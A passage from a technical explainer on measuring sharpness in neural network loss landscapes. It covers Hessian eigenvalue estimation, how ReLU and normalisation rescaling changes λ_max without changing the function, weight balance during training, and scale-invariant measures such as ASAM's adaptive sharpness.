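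Their experiments on Pythia-160M did not fully match the calculation. A few large eigenvalues stood out from the rest when ε was between 0.0001 and 0.001. At 0.00001 and at 0.01 they were no longer visible, and the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix. Someone using finite differences should therefore try several values of ε and check that λ_max stays the same.

A further problem with ReLU networks is that the computed Hessian leaves out the effect of their kinks. A ReLU's second derivative is zero everywhere except at its kink, where it is undefined, and software uses zero there too. Suppose a loss is the average of many functions ReLU(w − t), with the kinks t spread evenly between −1 and 1. As w increases from −1 to 1, it passes one kink after another and the slope rises steadily, so the average is almost exactly the smooth curve (w + 1)²/4. That curve has curvature ½, but software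 that differentiates the loss twice returns 0.

In this example, finite differences give about ½ when the step spans many kinks. For smooth losses, Granziol and Juarev prove that a related finite-difference formula, based on the loss itself, equals a weighted average of the curvature along the step. The two methods can therefore give different values for a ReLU network even if neither contains a mistake, because finite differences measure curvature over a short distance and the other method measures it at a point. Smooth activation functions have no kinks, so they remove this cause of the difference.

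### Attention and very large models

In language models, the main obstacle to differentiating twice has been the software for attention, the operation by which a transformer relates each token to the others. Ordinary attention builds N-by-N tables for N tokens. FlashAttention, the usual fast program, works through these tables in small tiles and never stores a whole one. It has code for the output and the first derivatives but not the second, so differentiating twice fails. *Momentum Streams* had to switch to ordinary attention to measure sharpness.

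Computing second derivatives through ordinary attention runs out of memory on long texts. Givans, Crawshaw and Liu (2026) tested this in *FlashBoB* with a single attention layer of GPT-2 Small on a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. At 8,192 tokens, with 12 attention heads and 4 texts at a time, one set of attention tables takes about 13 gigabytes in 32-bit precision. The second derivatives need several sets, so the calculation failed. Their September 2026 program computes exact second derivatives in tiles and handled 262,144 tokens on the same processor. In complete models, it allowed texts two to eight times as long as earlier exact methods did. The obstacle was therefore the software, and the new program largely removes it.

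Finite differences avoid the gap because they need only first derivatives. Granziol and Juarev also adapted them to models whose weights are split across many processors by having each processor shift its own share. For a model with 32 billion weights, one product over a batch of 80 texts took 22 seconds on eight processors. At that rate, 100 Lanczos steps would take about 37 minutes.

They then estimated the spectrum of OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model, using ten Lanczos steps on 64-token passages from Wikipedia. The spectrum contained extremely large negative eigenvalues. Granziol and Juarev take this to mean that the model had not memorised the text, so its loss would still fall steeply in some directions. If so, the model was far from a minimum of this loss, and plain power iteration might well have returned a negative number. They call the result only indicative, because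 they did not know how OpenAI had trained the model and lacked the resources to repeat the test with more data.

Rounding is another reason for caution. A vector of length 1 spread over 120 billion weights has typical entries of about 3 × 10⁻⁶. With their ε of 0.0001, computing the first Hessian-vector product would change a typical weight by only 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Near 0.02, a plausible size for a weight, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 2 × 10⁻⁹ apart, so rounding would erase the change. In Pythia-160M, the large eigenvalues disappeared at ε = 0.00001, where the typical change was 8 × 10⁻¹⁰. Rounding may affect later Lanczos vectors less if they are less evenly spread, but some of the negative eigenvalues could be numerical noise.

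### Estimating sharpness from random noise

Many researchers still avoid computing λ_max for large models. Kalra and colleagues note that the calculation can take hundreds of steps and sometimes fails to converge, and they propose a substitute that needs less computation, critical sharpness. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, call the true eigenvalue computationally infeasible for models with billions of weights. The work of Ramasinghe and colleagues suggests that computing it is feasible, though it takes a lot of computation, at least for models with up to 3 billion weights.

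Rofin and colleagues instead add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to every weight and measure how much the model's predictions change. They measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical, and average it over ten samples of noise and 4,000 texts. To test the method, they computed the true λ_max for versions of Pythia-14m, a model with 14 million weights, saved at different stages of training. The estimate and the true value rose and fell closely together.

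This supports using the estimate to follow a small model through training. It is less clear that the estimate can replace λ_max elsewhere, because adding noise in every direction gives a measure closer to the trace. For small noise, the expected divergence is half the noise variance multiplied by the trace of the Fisher matrix, which is related to the Hessian but has no negative eigenvalues. Even if the trace and λ_max rise and fall together within one training run, they can rank different models in opposite orders, as they did for the minima (10, 0, 0) and (6, 6, 6). The same noise per weight also moves a larger model further, typically a total distance of 0.9 for 8 billion weights compared with 0.04 for 14 million.

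In saved versions of five larger language models, the estimate rose during training, and in two of them it rose sharply when the learning rate began to fall. Rofin and colleagues then tried to reproduce this by training a 3-billion-parameter model for another 2,000 steps, with and without lowering the learning rate. The estimate followed a similar course in both runs and fell slightly. They suspect that the run was too short or that their different training data disturbed it. They did not compute the true λ_max for this model, so we cannot tell whether the sharpness did not rise or the estimate failed to reflect a rise.

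## How can rescaling the weights change the eigenvalue but not the network?

Two settings of a network's weights can give the same output for every input and still have very different values of λ_max. In 2017, Dinh and colleagues used this to argue that sharpness alone cannot explain generalisation. Networks with identical outputs make identical mistakes on new data, so they generalise equally well even if their sharpness differs.

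### Rescaling a ReLU layer

Doubling the input to a ReLU doubles its output, and in general ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z) for any positive number α.

A simple ReLU network with one hidden layer multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W₁, applies a ReLU to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix W₂. If we multiply W₁ by a positive number α, the output of every hidden unit is also multiplied by α. Dividing W₂ by α cancels this, so the network's output stays the same for every x, including inputs outside the training set.

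The same rescaling works in convolutional layers, and with any activation function for which multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. One example is the leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. If the hidden units also add constants (biases) to their inputs, we multiply those by α too. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) points out that each hidden unit can have its own α, so a layer of 1,000 units allows 1,000 independent rescalings.

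### What happens to the Hessian

Suppose we move one incoming weight by a small amount t. In the rescaled network, we have to move the same weight by αt to get the same change in loss. Rescaling therefore divides the slope by α and the curvature by α². For an outgoing weight, the matching distance is t/α, so rescaling multiplies the slope by α and the curvature by α². The mixed second derivative for one incoming and one outgoing weight stays the same, because the two factors cancel.

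In matrix form, the Hessian at the rescaled weights is

DHD,

where H is the original Hessian and D is a diagonal matrix with 1/α for every incoming weight and α for every outgoing one.

For the two-weight network at (1, 1), all four entries of H equal 1. Rescaling with α = 2 changes the weights to (2, ½), and D has ½ and 2 on its diagonal. DHD has rows (¼, 1) and (1, 4), which agrees with the general formula for the Hessian on the valley floor, whose rows are (v², 1) and (1, u²).

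Rescaling changes the curvature because it stretches some weight axes and shrinks others. Swapping two hidden units, along with their weights, also leaves the network's function unchanged, but it only reorders the rows and columns of H, so the eigenvalues stay the same.

### Why λ_max has no upper limit

Dinh and colleagues prove that if the Hessian at a minimum is not zero, some rescaling makes λ_max larger than any number M we care to name. The argument has three steps:

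1. At a minimum, no eigenvalue is negative. Since H is not zero, the sum of its eigenvalues is positive. This equals the sum of the diagonal entries, so at least one diagonal entry γ is positive.
2. A diagonal entry is the curvature along a single weight, and no direction has greater curvature than λ_max. So λ_max is at least γ.
3. If γ belongs to an incoming weight, rescaling changes it to γ/α², which exceeds M when α is below √(γ/M). If γ belongs to an outgoing weight, it becomes α²γ, which exceeds M when α is above √(M/γ).

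In the two-weight network, λ_max at a minimum is u² + v², and rescaling gives the following values.

| α | Weights (u, v) | Output for input 1 | λ_max | Worst rise in loss for ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0.011 |
| 3 | (3, ⅓) | 1 | 9.11 | 0.046 |
| 10 | (10, 0.1) | 1 | 100.01 | 0.50 |

At (10, 0.1), a step of length 0.1 can reduce v to zero, and the network then outputs 0 for every input. Dinh and colleagues use the same idea to show, without using second derivatives, that rescaling also raises Keskar's ε-sharpness. They shrink the first layer until the vector of all its weights has length ε. The ball of radius ε around the new weights then contains a network whose output does not depend on its input, so the highest loss in the ball is at least that of the best constant output.

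The sharper of two minima therefore does not always generalise worse. If network A generalises better than network B, we can rescale A's weights until A is the sharper of the two without changing how well it generalises. The same problem arises if we measure sharpness by the trace of the Hessian, because the trace at a minimum is at least λ_max, so rescaling can make it arbitrarily large too.

### Many steep directions and infinite volume

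Rescaling can also increase the number of steep directions, so counting them instead of measuring the steepest does not give a reliable measure of flatness either. Dinh and colleagues prove this for deeper ReLU networks, where we can multiply each weight matrix by its own positive factor without changing the function, as long as the factors multiply to 1. Suppose the Hessian at a minimum has r nonzero eigenvalues, and the smallest layer has n weights. Then, for any chosen number, some rescaling makes at least r − n eigenvalues larger than that number.

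If we shrink every layer except the smallest by a factor of β and enlarge the smallest layer to compensate, all the curvatures among the weights of the shrunken layers grow by a factor of β². Ignoring the n weights of the smallest layer removes at most n of the r nonzero eigenvalues, so at least r − n eigenvalues grow without limit as β increases. If r is 5,000 and n is 100, at least 4,900 eigenvalues can become as large as we like. The theorem gives only a lower bound. For the two-weight network, r − n = 0, so the theorem guarantees no large eigenvalues, although we have just seen that there can be one.

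Rescaling cannot change the number of zero eigenvalues, because D is invertible and DHD therefore has the same rank as H. This limits how many eigenvalues can become large. Dinh and colleagues conjecture that most could in thin, deep networks, but in a big image classifier probably only a small share could. In *Flatness is a False Friend*, Granziol (2020) calculated that at least 96% of the Hessian's eigenvalues should be zero for VGG-16, a network with 16 million weights, and found that measured spectra largely agreed.

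Rescaling also makes the volume of the low-loss region infinite in these networks. If the loss stays low in a small box around a minimum, rescaling the box gives another region with exactly the same losses. With n₁ incoming and n₂ outgoing weights, the new region has α^(n₁ − n₂) times the volume of the original box, so we can make it as large as we like if n₁ and n₂ differ.

If the two layers have the same number of weights, rescaling preserves the volume of a low-loss region but produces infinitely many copies of it. In the two-weight network, a square of side 0.2 around (1, 1) has an area of 0.04, and the loss is at most 0.022 throughout it. Rescaling by α = 2, 4, 8 and so on gives rectangles around (2, ½), (4, ¼), (8, ⅛) and further points, each with the same area and the same limit on the loss. The rectangles don't overlap, so their total area is infinite, and the intermediate values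 of α join them into a single region.

### Why rescaling cannot flatten without limit

The construction works much better in one direction than in the other. Every minimum of the two-weight network has v = 1/u, so

λ_max = u² + 1/u² = 2 + (u − 1/u)².

The square is never negative, so λ_max cannot fall below 2. It reaches 2 only when u and v have the same size, as at (1, 1). Such a point is called balanced.

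A similar lower limit exists for any ReLU network with one hidden layer. Let λ₁ be the largest eigenvalue of the part of H that involves only incoming weights, and λ₂ the largest for outgoing weights. Rescaling changes them to λ₁/α² and α²λ₂, whose product is always λ₁λ₂. The larger of the two is therefore at least √(λ₁λ₂), and λ_max is at least as large as either. λ_max is also no larger than their sum, which is 2√(λ₁λ₂) when we choose α to make them equal. So the smallest λ_max that a single α can achieve lies between √(λ₁λ₂) and 2√(λ₁λ₂). In the two-weight network, λ₁ and λ₂ both equal 1 at (1, 1), and the smallest λ_max is 2, the top of this range.

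The smallest trace that rescaling can produce has an exact formula. If the diagonal entries of H sum to A for the incoming weights and B for the outgoing ones, the trace after rescaling is A/α² + α²B. This is smallest when the two terms are equal, and the minimum is 2√(AB). *Minimum sharpness* (Ibayashi, Hamaguchi and Imaizumi, 2021) extends this to a network with K layers and no biases, where the smallest trace is K times the geometric mean of the layers' traces. The paper proposes this minimum as a measure of sharpness, since rescaling whole layers does not change it. Rescaling a single hidden unit still can, because it alters the traces of the layers on either side by amounts that need not cancel.

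Rescaling can therefore make λ_max misleadingly high more easily than misleadingly low. A network with λ_max = 100 may only be badly balanced, but a network with λ_max = 5 must have a floor of at most 5, because no rescaling can bring a network with a floor of 50 down to 5. This holds only for networks without normalisation layers.

### Normalisation layers

Many networks contain layers that put their inputs on a standard scale. Batch normalisation, for example, takes the input to a unit, subtracts its average over a batch of examples, and divides by its standard deviation. Doubling the weights leading into the unit doubles both the deviations from the average and the standard deviation, so the result is unchanged and no other layer's weights need to change.

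For a weight vector w with this property, L(cw) = L(w) for every positive c, so the loss depends on the direction of w but not on its length. Moving by d from w changes the loss by the same amount as moving by cd from cw, so the gradient at cw is 1/c times the gradient at w, and the Hessian is 1/c² times the Hessian at w. Lyu, Li and Arora (2022) use these two rules in *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Normalization Layers* to study how such networks train.

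A simple loss with this property is ½b²/(a² + b²), which depends only on the direction of the vector (a, b). It is zero wherever b = 0. At the minimum (a, 0), the curvature in the b direction is 1/a², which is 1 at (1, 0), 100 at (0.1, 0) and 0.01 at (10, 0). The curvature is greater when the vector is shorter because a sideways step of a given length turns it through a larger angle.

Here λ_max approaches zero as w gets longer, with no balanced point to stop the flattening, and infinity as w gets shorter. Dinh and colleagues reach the same conclusion for weight normalisation, which stores a weight vector's length and direction separately.

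In practice, only some of a network's weights are scale-invariant in this sense. *Weight-norm Criticality* (Li, Zhou and Xu, 2026) shows that the result then holds only in part. Multiplying the scale-invariant weights by α multiplies their own part of the Hessian by 1/α², and λ_max for the whole network is at least as large as the largest eigenvalue of that part. Shrinking these weights therefore still raises λ_max without limit. Enlarging them can lower λ_max only so far, because λ_max cannot fall below the largest eigenvalue of the part of the Hessian for the other weights, which does not change. When Li and colleagues shrank the scale-invariant weights of a trained ResNet-50, λ_max rose rapidly, in line with their bound.

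Transformers are only approximately scale-invariant. *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026) calls the assumption of exact invariance "a strong idealisation" and lists several things that break the invariance, including biases, the connections that carry a layer's input around it, and a final layer with no normalisation after it.

If all the weights are scale-invariant, the problem is easily fixed by rescaling w to length 1 before measuring. Lyu and colleagues call the result spherical sharpness, and it equals λ_max multiplied by the squared length of w. It can behave quite differently from λ_max during training. Gradient descent usually raises λ_max to about 2/η, where η is the step size, and then holds it there. But in a VGG-11 image classifier that Lyu and colleagues had made fully scale-invariant, spherical sharpness kept falling for about 47,000 steps after the network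 had fitted all its training examples, which could not be seen from λ_max alone. Over those steps, test accuracy rose from 69.1% to 72.0%.

### Does training reach such points?

The rescaling theorems refute the claim that a sharp minimum must generalise poorly, but they don't settle whether sharpness is informative about the minima that training actually finds. In their 2022 workshop paper *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton object that the rescaled networks are unnatural and that stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random batch of examples at each step, would probably not reach them. They are also critical of λ_max, but they want evidence against it from networks that ordinary training produces.

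The two-weight network shows how much force the objection has. As mentioned earlier, its imbalance, u² − v², stays constant under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The reason is that u changes at the rate −rv and v at the rate −ru, where r is the error uv − 1, so u² and v² both change at the rate −2ruv. Since (u² + v²)² = (u² − v²)² + 4u²v² and uv = 1 at the end of training, the final sharpness depends only on the starting weights:

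λ_max = √((u₀² − v₀²)² + 4).

If both weights start between −1 and 1, the imbalance is at most 1 in size, and any minimum that training reaches has λ_max between 2 and 2.24. To finish at (10, 0.1), where λ_max is 100.01, u would have to start at nearly 10 or higher. Gradient flow never moves along the valley of equivalent networks, so it reaches a minimum with very unequal weights only if it starts with a large imbalance.

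The same law holds for large networks. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, prove it for each hidden unit in a fully connected network with ReLU, leaky ReLU or linear activations. Under gradient flow, the squared length of the unit's incoming weights minus the squared length of its outgoing weights never changes. This is because rescaling a unit does not change the loss, so the gradient has no component along the rescaling direction, which is the direction that would change this difference. For convolutional networks, they prove the corresponding result for whole layers. They add that the usual random initialisations make the differences small, which helps to explain why the layers of trained networks tend to have similar weight norms.

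*A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) shows that the law is exact when scaling the activation function's input scales its output by the same factor, and that other activation functions break it. The proof also assumes that the weights move exactly along the gradient. The popular optimiser Adam adjusts the step for each weight separately, so its updates do not follow the gradient exactly and can change the balance.

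Real training takes steps of finite size, which can reduce the imbalance in the two-weight network. *The Map Behind the Flow* (Hofmann, 2026) shows that each step multiplies the imbalance by exactly 1 − η²r², so it shrinks whenever the error r is not zero and |ηr| is below √2. The effect is small for small steps. With η = 0.01 and r = −1, one step removes a hundredth of a percent of the imbalance. With η = 0.4 the effect can be substantial. Starting from (2, 0), gradient descent with this step size ends with λ_max of about 3.65, while gradient flow ends with about 4.47.

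Kreisler and colleagues prove a related result for products of any number of weights. At each point in training, they consider the sharpness of the minimum that gradient flow would reach from there. For a broad set of starting points and step sizes, gradient descent never increases this sharpness. In their experiments, it also fell steadily for several practical networks, including a ResNet-20. So in these cases training tends to move away from the extreme points that rescaling produces.

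Weight decay also pushes networks without normalisation towards balanced weights. Adding a penalty ½γ(u² + v²) to the loss of the two-weight network makes the imbalance shrink at the rate 2γ under gradient flow. For γ = 0.0005 and η = 0.1, the imbalance halves about every 6,900 steps. The penalty favours balance because, among weights that give the same function, the balanced ones have the smallest total squared length. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves this equivalence between balance and minimum length for a broad class of models that multiply arrays of weights together. The connection with sharpness is especially direct in the two-weight network, where the squared length u² + v² equals λ_max at a minimum.

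However, more balance does not always mean a smaller λ_max, because weight decay has other effects. Granziol trained a logistic regression on images of handwritten digits. This model has a single layer of weights, so there is nothing to balance. λ_max was 12.26 without weight decay, 14.17 with a decay coefficient of 0.0001, and 15.84 with a coefficient of 0.0005. The cross-entropy loss used here becomes flatter as the weights grow and the predictions become more confident, and weight decay limits that growth.

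The objection that training does not reach rescaled points is much weaker for networks with normalisation layers. Weight decay shortens their scale-invariant weight vectors, which raises λ_max without changing the function. Li and colleagues trained a five-layer network with batch normalisation on the same kind of digit images and found that stronger weight decay led to minima with a larger λ_max. The weights had moved mainly towards the point where the scale-invariant layers are zero, so weight decay, an ordinary training setting, had much the same effect as an artificial rescaling. Two such networks trained with different amounts of weight decay can therefore differ in λ_max largely because their weights differ in length.

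Even without normalisation, the objection covers only the extreme cases. Both (½, ½) and (2, 0) are plausible starting points for training the two-weight network, and gradient flow from them reaches the same function with values of λ_max that differ by a factor of more than two. If the networks in a study differ in λ_max by a factor of two or three, differences in balance could account for much of that, particularly when the networks also differ in architecture, initialisation or optimiser. Comparing networks that share all three is safer.

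### Gradients change under rescaling too

Granziol also replies that the argument proves too much, because rescaling changes gradients as well as Hessians. At (1.1, 1.1), the gradient of the two-weight network has length 0.33. Rescaling by 10 takes the weights to (11, 0.11), where the network computes the same function but the gradient has length 2.31 and points almost entirely along v. Enough rescaling can make any nonzero gradient arbitrarily long, yet nobody concludes that gradients are useless for training. Granziol says that in practice people choose one way of writing the network and keep to it, so whether λ_max predicts generalisation has to be tested by experiment.

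A quantity can depend on how we write the weights and still be useful. But gradients and sharpness are used differently. Gradient descent uses the gradient at a single point to choose the next step, without comparing the gradients of two separately trained networks. We use a measure of generalisation to compare such networks, so it matters if two networks with the same function get different scores. Also, at a minimum of the loss, the gradient stays zero however we rescale the weights, while λ_max changes.

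The comparison with gradients is more useful for understanding training, which rescaling does affect. Du and colleagues note that when one layer's weights are very small and the next layer's are very large, a tiny change to the small layer can change its gradient greatly. Gradient descent is stable near (1, 1) for step sizes up to 1, but near (10, 0.1) only up to about 0.02, although the two networks give the same output for every input.

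## How does adaptive sharpness correct for scale?

A step of length 0.1 changes each weight of the two-weight network by at most 10% at (1, 1), but it can reduce v to zero at (10, 0.1). Adaptive sharpness removes this difference by measuring each weight's change relative to its size, so a weight of 10 can move a hundred times as far as a weight of 0.1.

### The definition

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, define the adaptive sharpness at weights w as

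max L(w + d) − L(w) over all d with ‖T_w⁻¹d‖ ≤ ρ.

The matrix T_w depends on the weights. In its simplest form, it is diagonal with entries |w₁|, …, |wₙ|, so T_w⁻¹ turns each change dᵢ into a fractional change dᵢ/|wᵢ|. The region of allowed steps is then an ellipsoid that extends ρ|wᵢ| along weight i. If we measure T_w⁻¹d by its largest absolute entry instead of its ordinary length, the region is a box in which each weight wᵢ can change by up to ρ|wᵢ|. Replacing T_w with the identity matrix gives the ordinary worst-case rise within a ball.

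In the two-weight network, we can write the changed weights as u(1 + s) and v(1 + t), where s and t are fractional changes. At a minimum uv = 1, so the loss after the change is

½((1 + s)(1 + t) − 1)²,

which contains neither u nor v. For ρ = 0.1, the worst case is s = t = 0.0707, and the loss rises by 0.0107 at every point on the valley floor. Within an ordinary ball, it rose by up to 0.50 at (10, 0.1).

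### Why rescaling makes no difference

Let A be a diagonal matrix of positive factors such that L(Aw) = L(w) for every w. Kwon and colleagues require that

T_Aw⁻¹A = T_w⁻¹

for every such A. The invariance then follows in three steps:

1. Take any allowed step d from w, and consider the step Ad from the rescaled weights Aw. Its normalised length is ‖T_Aw⁻¹Ad‖ = ‖T_w⁻¹d‖, so it is also allowed.
2. The loss after this step is L(Aw + Ad) = L(A(w + d)) = L(w + d).
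3. Since A is invertible, every allowed step from Aw has the form Ad for some allowed step d from w. The two regions therefore contain exactly the same losses and have the same maximum.

The proof doesn't use second derivatives, so it holds for any ρ and away from a minimum as well as at one.

The element-wise operator, which has |wᵢ| on its diagonal, meets the requirement. Multiplying a weight by a positive number multiplies |wᵢ| by the same number, so the fractional change in the weight stays the same.

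### Layers, filters and biases

Using one number for a whole layer, such as its norm (the length of the vector of all its weights), would be simpler, but it fails when we rescale a single hidden unit. Suppose a layer has two units with one incoming weight each, 3 and 4. The layer's norm is 5, so either weight can move by up to 5ρ. If we double the first unit's incoming weight and halve its outgoing one, the layer becomes (6, 4), with a norm of about 7.2. To meet the requirement, the first weight's limit would have to double to 10ρ while the second's stayed at 5ρ, but both become about 7.2ρ. Kwon and colleagues exclude layer norms for this reason.

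Adaptive sharpness can also use a filter-wise operator. A filter is the group of weights in a convolutional layer that produces one output channel. The operator assigns each weight in a filter the norm of that filter, and every other weight its own absolute value. In a network without convolutional layers, it is the same as the element-wise operator.

The filter-wise operator cancels the effect of rescaling whole layers, and of rescaling a filter directly followed by batch normalisation, which needs no compensating change elsewhere. Kwon and colleagues say that it also cancels the effect of rescaling single channels, but it does not when the compensating change is made in a convolutional layer. Multiplying a whole filter by α multiplies its norm by α, as required, but the next layer's weights are divided by α only where they read this channel. Those weights are just part of each filter there,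 so the filters' norms do not shrink by a factor of α, and the operator fails in the same way as the layer norm did.

The filter-wise operator works better when some weights are zero. Under the element-wise operator, a zero weight cannot move. The scale-invariant loss ½b²/(a² + b²) has its minima at (a, 0), so its element-wise adaptive sharpness there is zero, even though the loss rises when b moves. If we treat (a, b) as one filter, b can move in proportion to a. This multiplies the curvature 1/a² by a², giving 1 at every minimum, the same as the spherical sharpness. The element-wise result also depends on the choice of axes in weight space. If we rotated the axes by 45 degrees, so that the two weights were equal at the minimum, it would be ½ instead of 0.

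Biases have a further symmetry. A softmax classifier converts its outputs, called logits, into probabilities that depend only on the differences between the logits, so adding 5 to every output bias does not change the probabilities. But if each bias could move in proportion to its size, biases of 0.1 and −0.1 could hardly move, while the equivalent biases 5.1 and 4.9 could move much further. Kwon and colleagues show that using constants for the biases in T_w removes this dependence. However, hidden-layer biases, which rescaling multiplies by α, then lose their correction for scale. Kwon and colleagues left out the scaling for biases because it did not improve accuracy in their tests.

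### The corrected Hessian

We can write any allowed step as d = T_w s, where s has length at most ρ. At a minimum, the second-order formula for the rise in loss becomes

½dᵀHd = ½sᵀ(T_w H T_w)s.

Since s can be any vector in an ordinary ball, the argument that gave ½ρ²λ_max for raw sharpness applies again. Adaptive sharpness is therefore

½ρ² λ_max(T_w H T_w),

plus a remainder of order ρ³. With the element-wise operator, the entry of the corrected matrix in row i and column j is |wᵢ||wⱼ|Hᵢⱼ. Andriushchenko and colleagues give this formula.

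At a minimum of the two-weight network, the Hessian H has rows (v², 1) and (1, u²). For positive weights, the correction multiplies the diagonal entries by u² and v² and the off-diagonal entries by uv. Since uv = 1, all four entries become 1, and the eigenvalues are 2 and 0.

| Weights (u, v) | Rows of H | λ_max of H | Rows of the corrected matrix | λ_max of the corrected matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
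| (1, 1) | (1, 1), (1, 1) | 2 | (1, 1), (1, 1) | 2 |
| (3, ⅓) | (0.11, 1), (1, 9) | 9.11 | (1, 1), (1, 1) | 2 |
| (10, 0.1) | (0.01, 1), (1, 100) | 100.01 | (1, 1), (1, 1) | 2 |

The same cancellation happens in larger networks. Rescaling the weights to Aw changes H to A⁻¹HA⁻¹ and the element-wise T_w to AT_w, so the factors of A cancel. The corrected matrix therefore stays the same, and so does its trace, the sum of wᵢ²Hᵢᵢ. If each weight receives small random noise with a standard deviation of ρ|wᵢ|, the loss rises on average by ½ρ² times this trace.

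Computing the corrected eigenvalue takes no more Hessian-vector products than computing λ_max. At each step of power iteration, we multiply the i-th entry of z by |wᵢ|, compute the Hessian-vector product, and multiply the i-th entry of the result by |wᵢ| again. For larger radii, where the second-order formula is inaccurate, Andriushchenko and colleagues search for the worst point directly with Auto-PGD, which sets step sizes automatically. They found that 20 steps were typically enough.

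Kwon and colleagues add a small constant c to each diagonal entry of T_w for stability, which also allows zero weights to be perturbed. The invariance is then only approximate. With c = 0.01, the value in their image experiments, the corrected eigenvalue is 2.04 at (1, 1) and 2.21 at (10, 0.1).

Keskar's box, in which each weight can move by ε(|wᵢ| + 1), has the same form with c = 1. Kwon and colleagues treat it as a special case of adaptive sharpness, but much of the dependence on scale remains at c = 1. The second-order formula gives a worst-case rise in Keskar's box of 8ε² at (1, 1) and 73ε² at (10, 0.1).

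### Training with ASAM

Adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation, or ASAM, is SAM with the ball replaced by the adaptive region. Like SAM, it approximates the loss as linear to find the worst point. The rise to maximise is then g·d = (T_w g)·s, where g is the gradient. The best s of length ρ points along T_w g, so the uphill step is

d = T_w s = ρ T_w²g / ‖T_w g‖.

As in SAM, the update to w then uses the gradient at w + d.

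Kwon and colleagues illustrate how ASAM differs from SAM with the loss |u·ReLU(v) − 0.04|. When training starts at (0.3, 0.033), SAM with ρ = 0.05 never reaches a minimum. The output at the start is about 0.01, below the target of 0.04, so lowering the output raises the loss. SAM's uphill step is almost entirely along v and takes v from 0.033 to about −0.017. There the ReLU outputs zero and the gradient vanishes, so SAM's update is zero and the weights stay at their starting values. ASAM's uphill step shrinks both weights by the same fraction, ρ/√2, so v stays positive for any ρ below √2, which is the limit that Kwon and colleagues give.

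ASAM's training path still depends on scale, because the correction applies only to the uphill step. For example, with ρ = 0.1, the uphill step raises every weight by 7.07% in the equivalent two-weight networks at (1.1, 1.1) and (11, 0.11). The gradient at the raised weights is (0.456, 0.456) for the first network and (0.0456, 4.56) for the second. With a step size of 0.1, the first network's output moves from 1.21 to 1.11, closer to the target of 1, while the second's falls from 1.21 to about −3.8.

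Kwon and colleagues compared ASAM with SAM and with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on three sets of photographs: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have small images in 10 and 100 classes, and the much larger ImageNet. Some of the test accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Data and network | SGD | SAM | ASAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 91.00 | 92.00 | 93.33 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 96.34 | 96.98 | 97.28 |
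| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 73.12 | 75.16 | 75.86 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 81.56 | 83.42 | 83.68 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 75.79 | 76.39 | 76.63 |

On the two CIFAR datasets, ASAM had higher average accuracy than SAM in all 16 comparisons, by less than one percentage point in 14 of them. SGD trained for twice as many passes through the data, which roughly offsets the second gradient that SAM and ASAM compute at each step. The comparison with SAM is less fair because Kwon and colleagues searched for ASAM's radius on the CIFAR tasks but took SAM's from the earlier SAM paper, so better tuning could explain part of the small gain. They also report the highest test accuracy each run reached, which tends to overstate every method's performance. In a separate test with wrong labels on 80% of the training images, ASAM scored 67.7%, below both SAM (69.9%) and SGD (68.4%), although it did best at lower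 noise levels.

The theory behind ASAM is not fully scale-invariant either. Kwon and colleagues prove an upper bound on the loss on new data. The bound is the worst-case training loss plus a term that increases with ‖w‖²/(c²ρ²). Rescaling changes ‖w‖², so two networks that compute the same function can have different bounds. With c = 0.01, the ratio is also 10,000 times larger than ‖w‖²/ρ².

### Other ways to divide out the scale

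The correction closest to λ_max itself multiplies it by the squared size of the weights. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2019), in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, take one layer at a time and use

‖w_l‖² × λ_max(H_l),

where w_l contains the weights of layer l and H_l is the part of the Hessian for those weights. If rescaling multiplies the layer by α, it divides H_l by α² and multiplies ‖w_l‖² by α², so the product stays the same. The paper acknowledges that rescaling a single unit can still change it, for the reason that layer norms fail in adaptive sharpness. It therefore also proposes a measure for each unit j, w_jᵀH_jw_j, which is the second derivative of the loss as all the unit's incoming weights grow by the same fraction. This is invariant to rescaling single units. But it covers only one direction per unit, so it can be small when the loss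 is steep in others.

Rangamani, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *A Scale Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Network Minima*, treat all the layers together. They regard all the settings of the weights that layer-wise rescaling connects as a single point, and call the space of such points a quotient manifold. To measure distances in it, they define the squared length of a step d as

‖d₁‖²/‖W₁‖² + … + ‖d_K‖²/‖W_K‖²,

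where d_l is the part of the step in layer l and W_l is that layer's weights. Their sharpness is the largest value of dᵀHd over all steps of length 1. This equals the largest eigenvalue of T_w H T_w when T_w gives every weight the norm of its layer. In the two-weight network, each layer has one weight, so the result is 2 at every minimum, as with adaptive sharpness.

Rangamani and colleagues compute the measure by power iteration, multiplying each layer's part of the Hessian-vector product by ‖W_l‖². They tested its invariance by rescaling the layers of two networks. Rescaling the layers of a three-layer network by 100, 30 and 1/3000 changed the computed value by less than one part in a million. The largest change for a five-layer convolutional network was about five parts in a million.

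*Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) found that rescaling visibly changed the small eigenvalues of the ordinary Hessian but left the eigenvalues on the quotient space numerically identical. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) gives an upper limit on its quotient sharpness proportional to B/η, where B is the batch size and η the learning rate. The limit holds if a step of SGD near a minimum does not increase the expected squared distance from that minimum.

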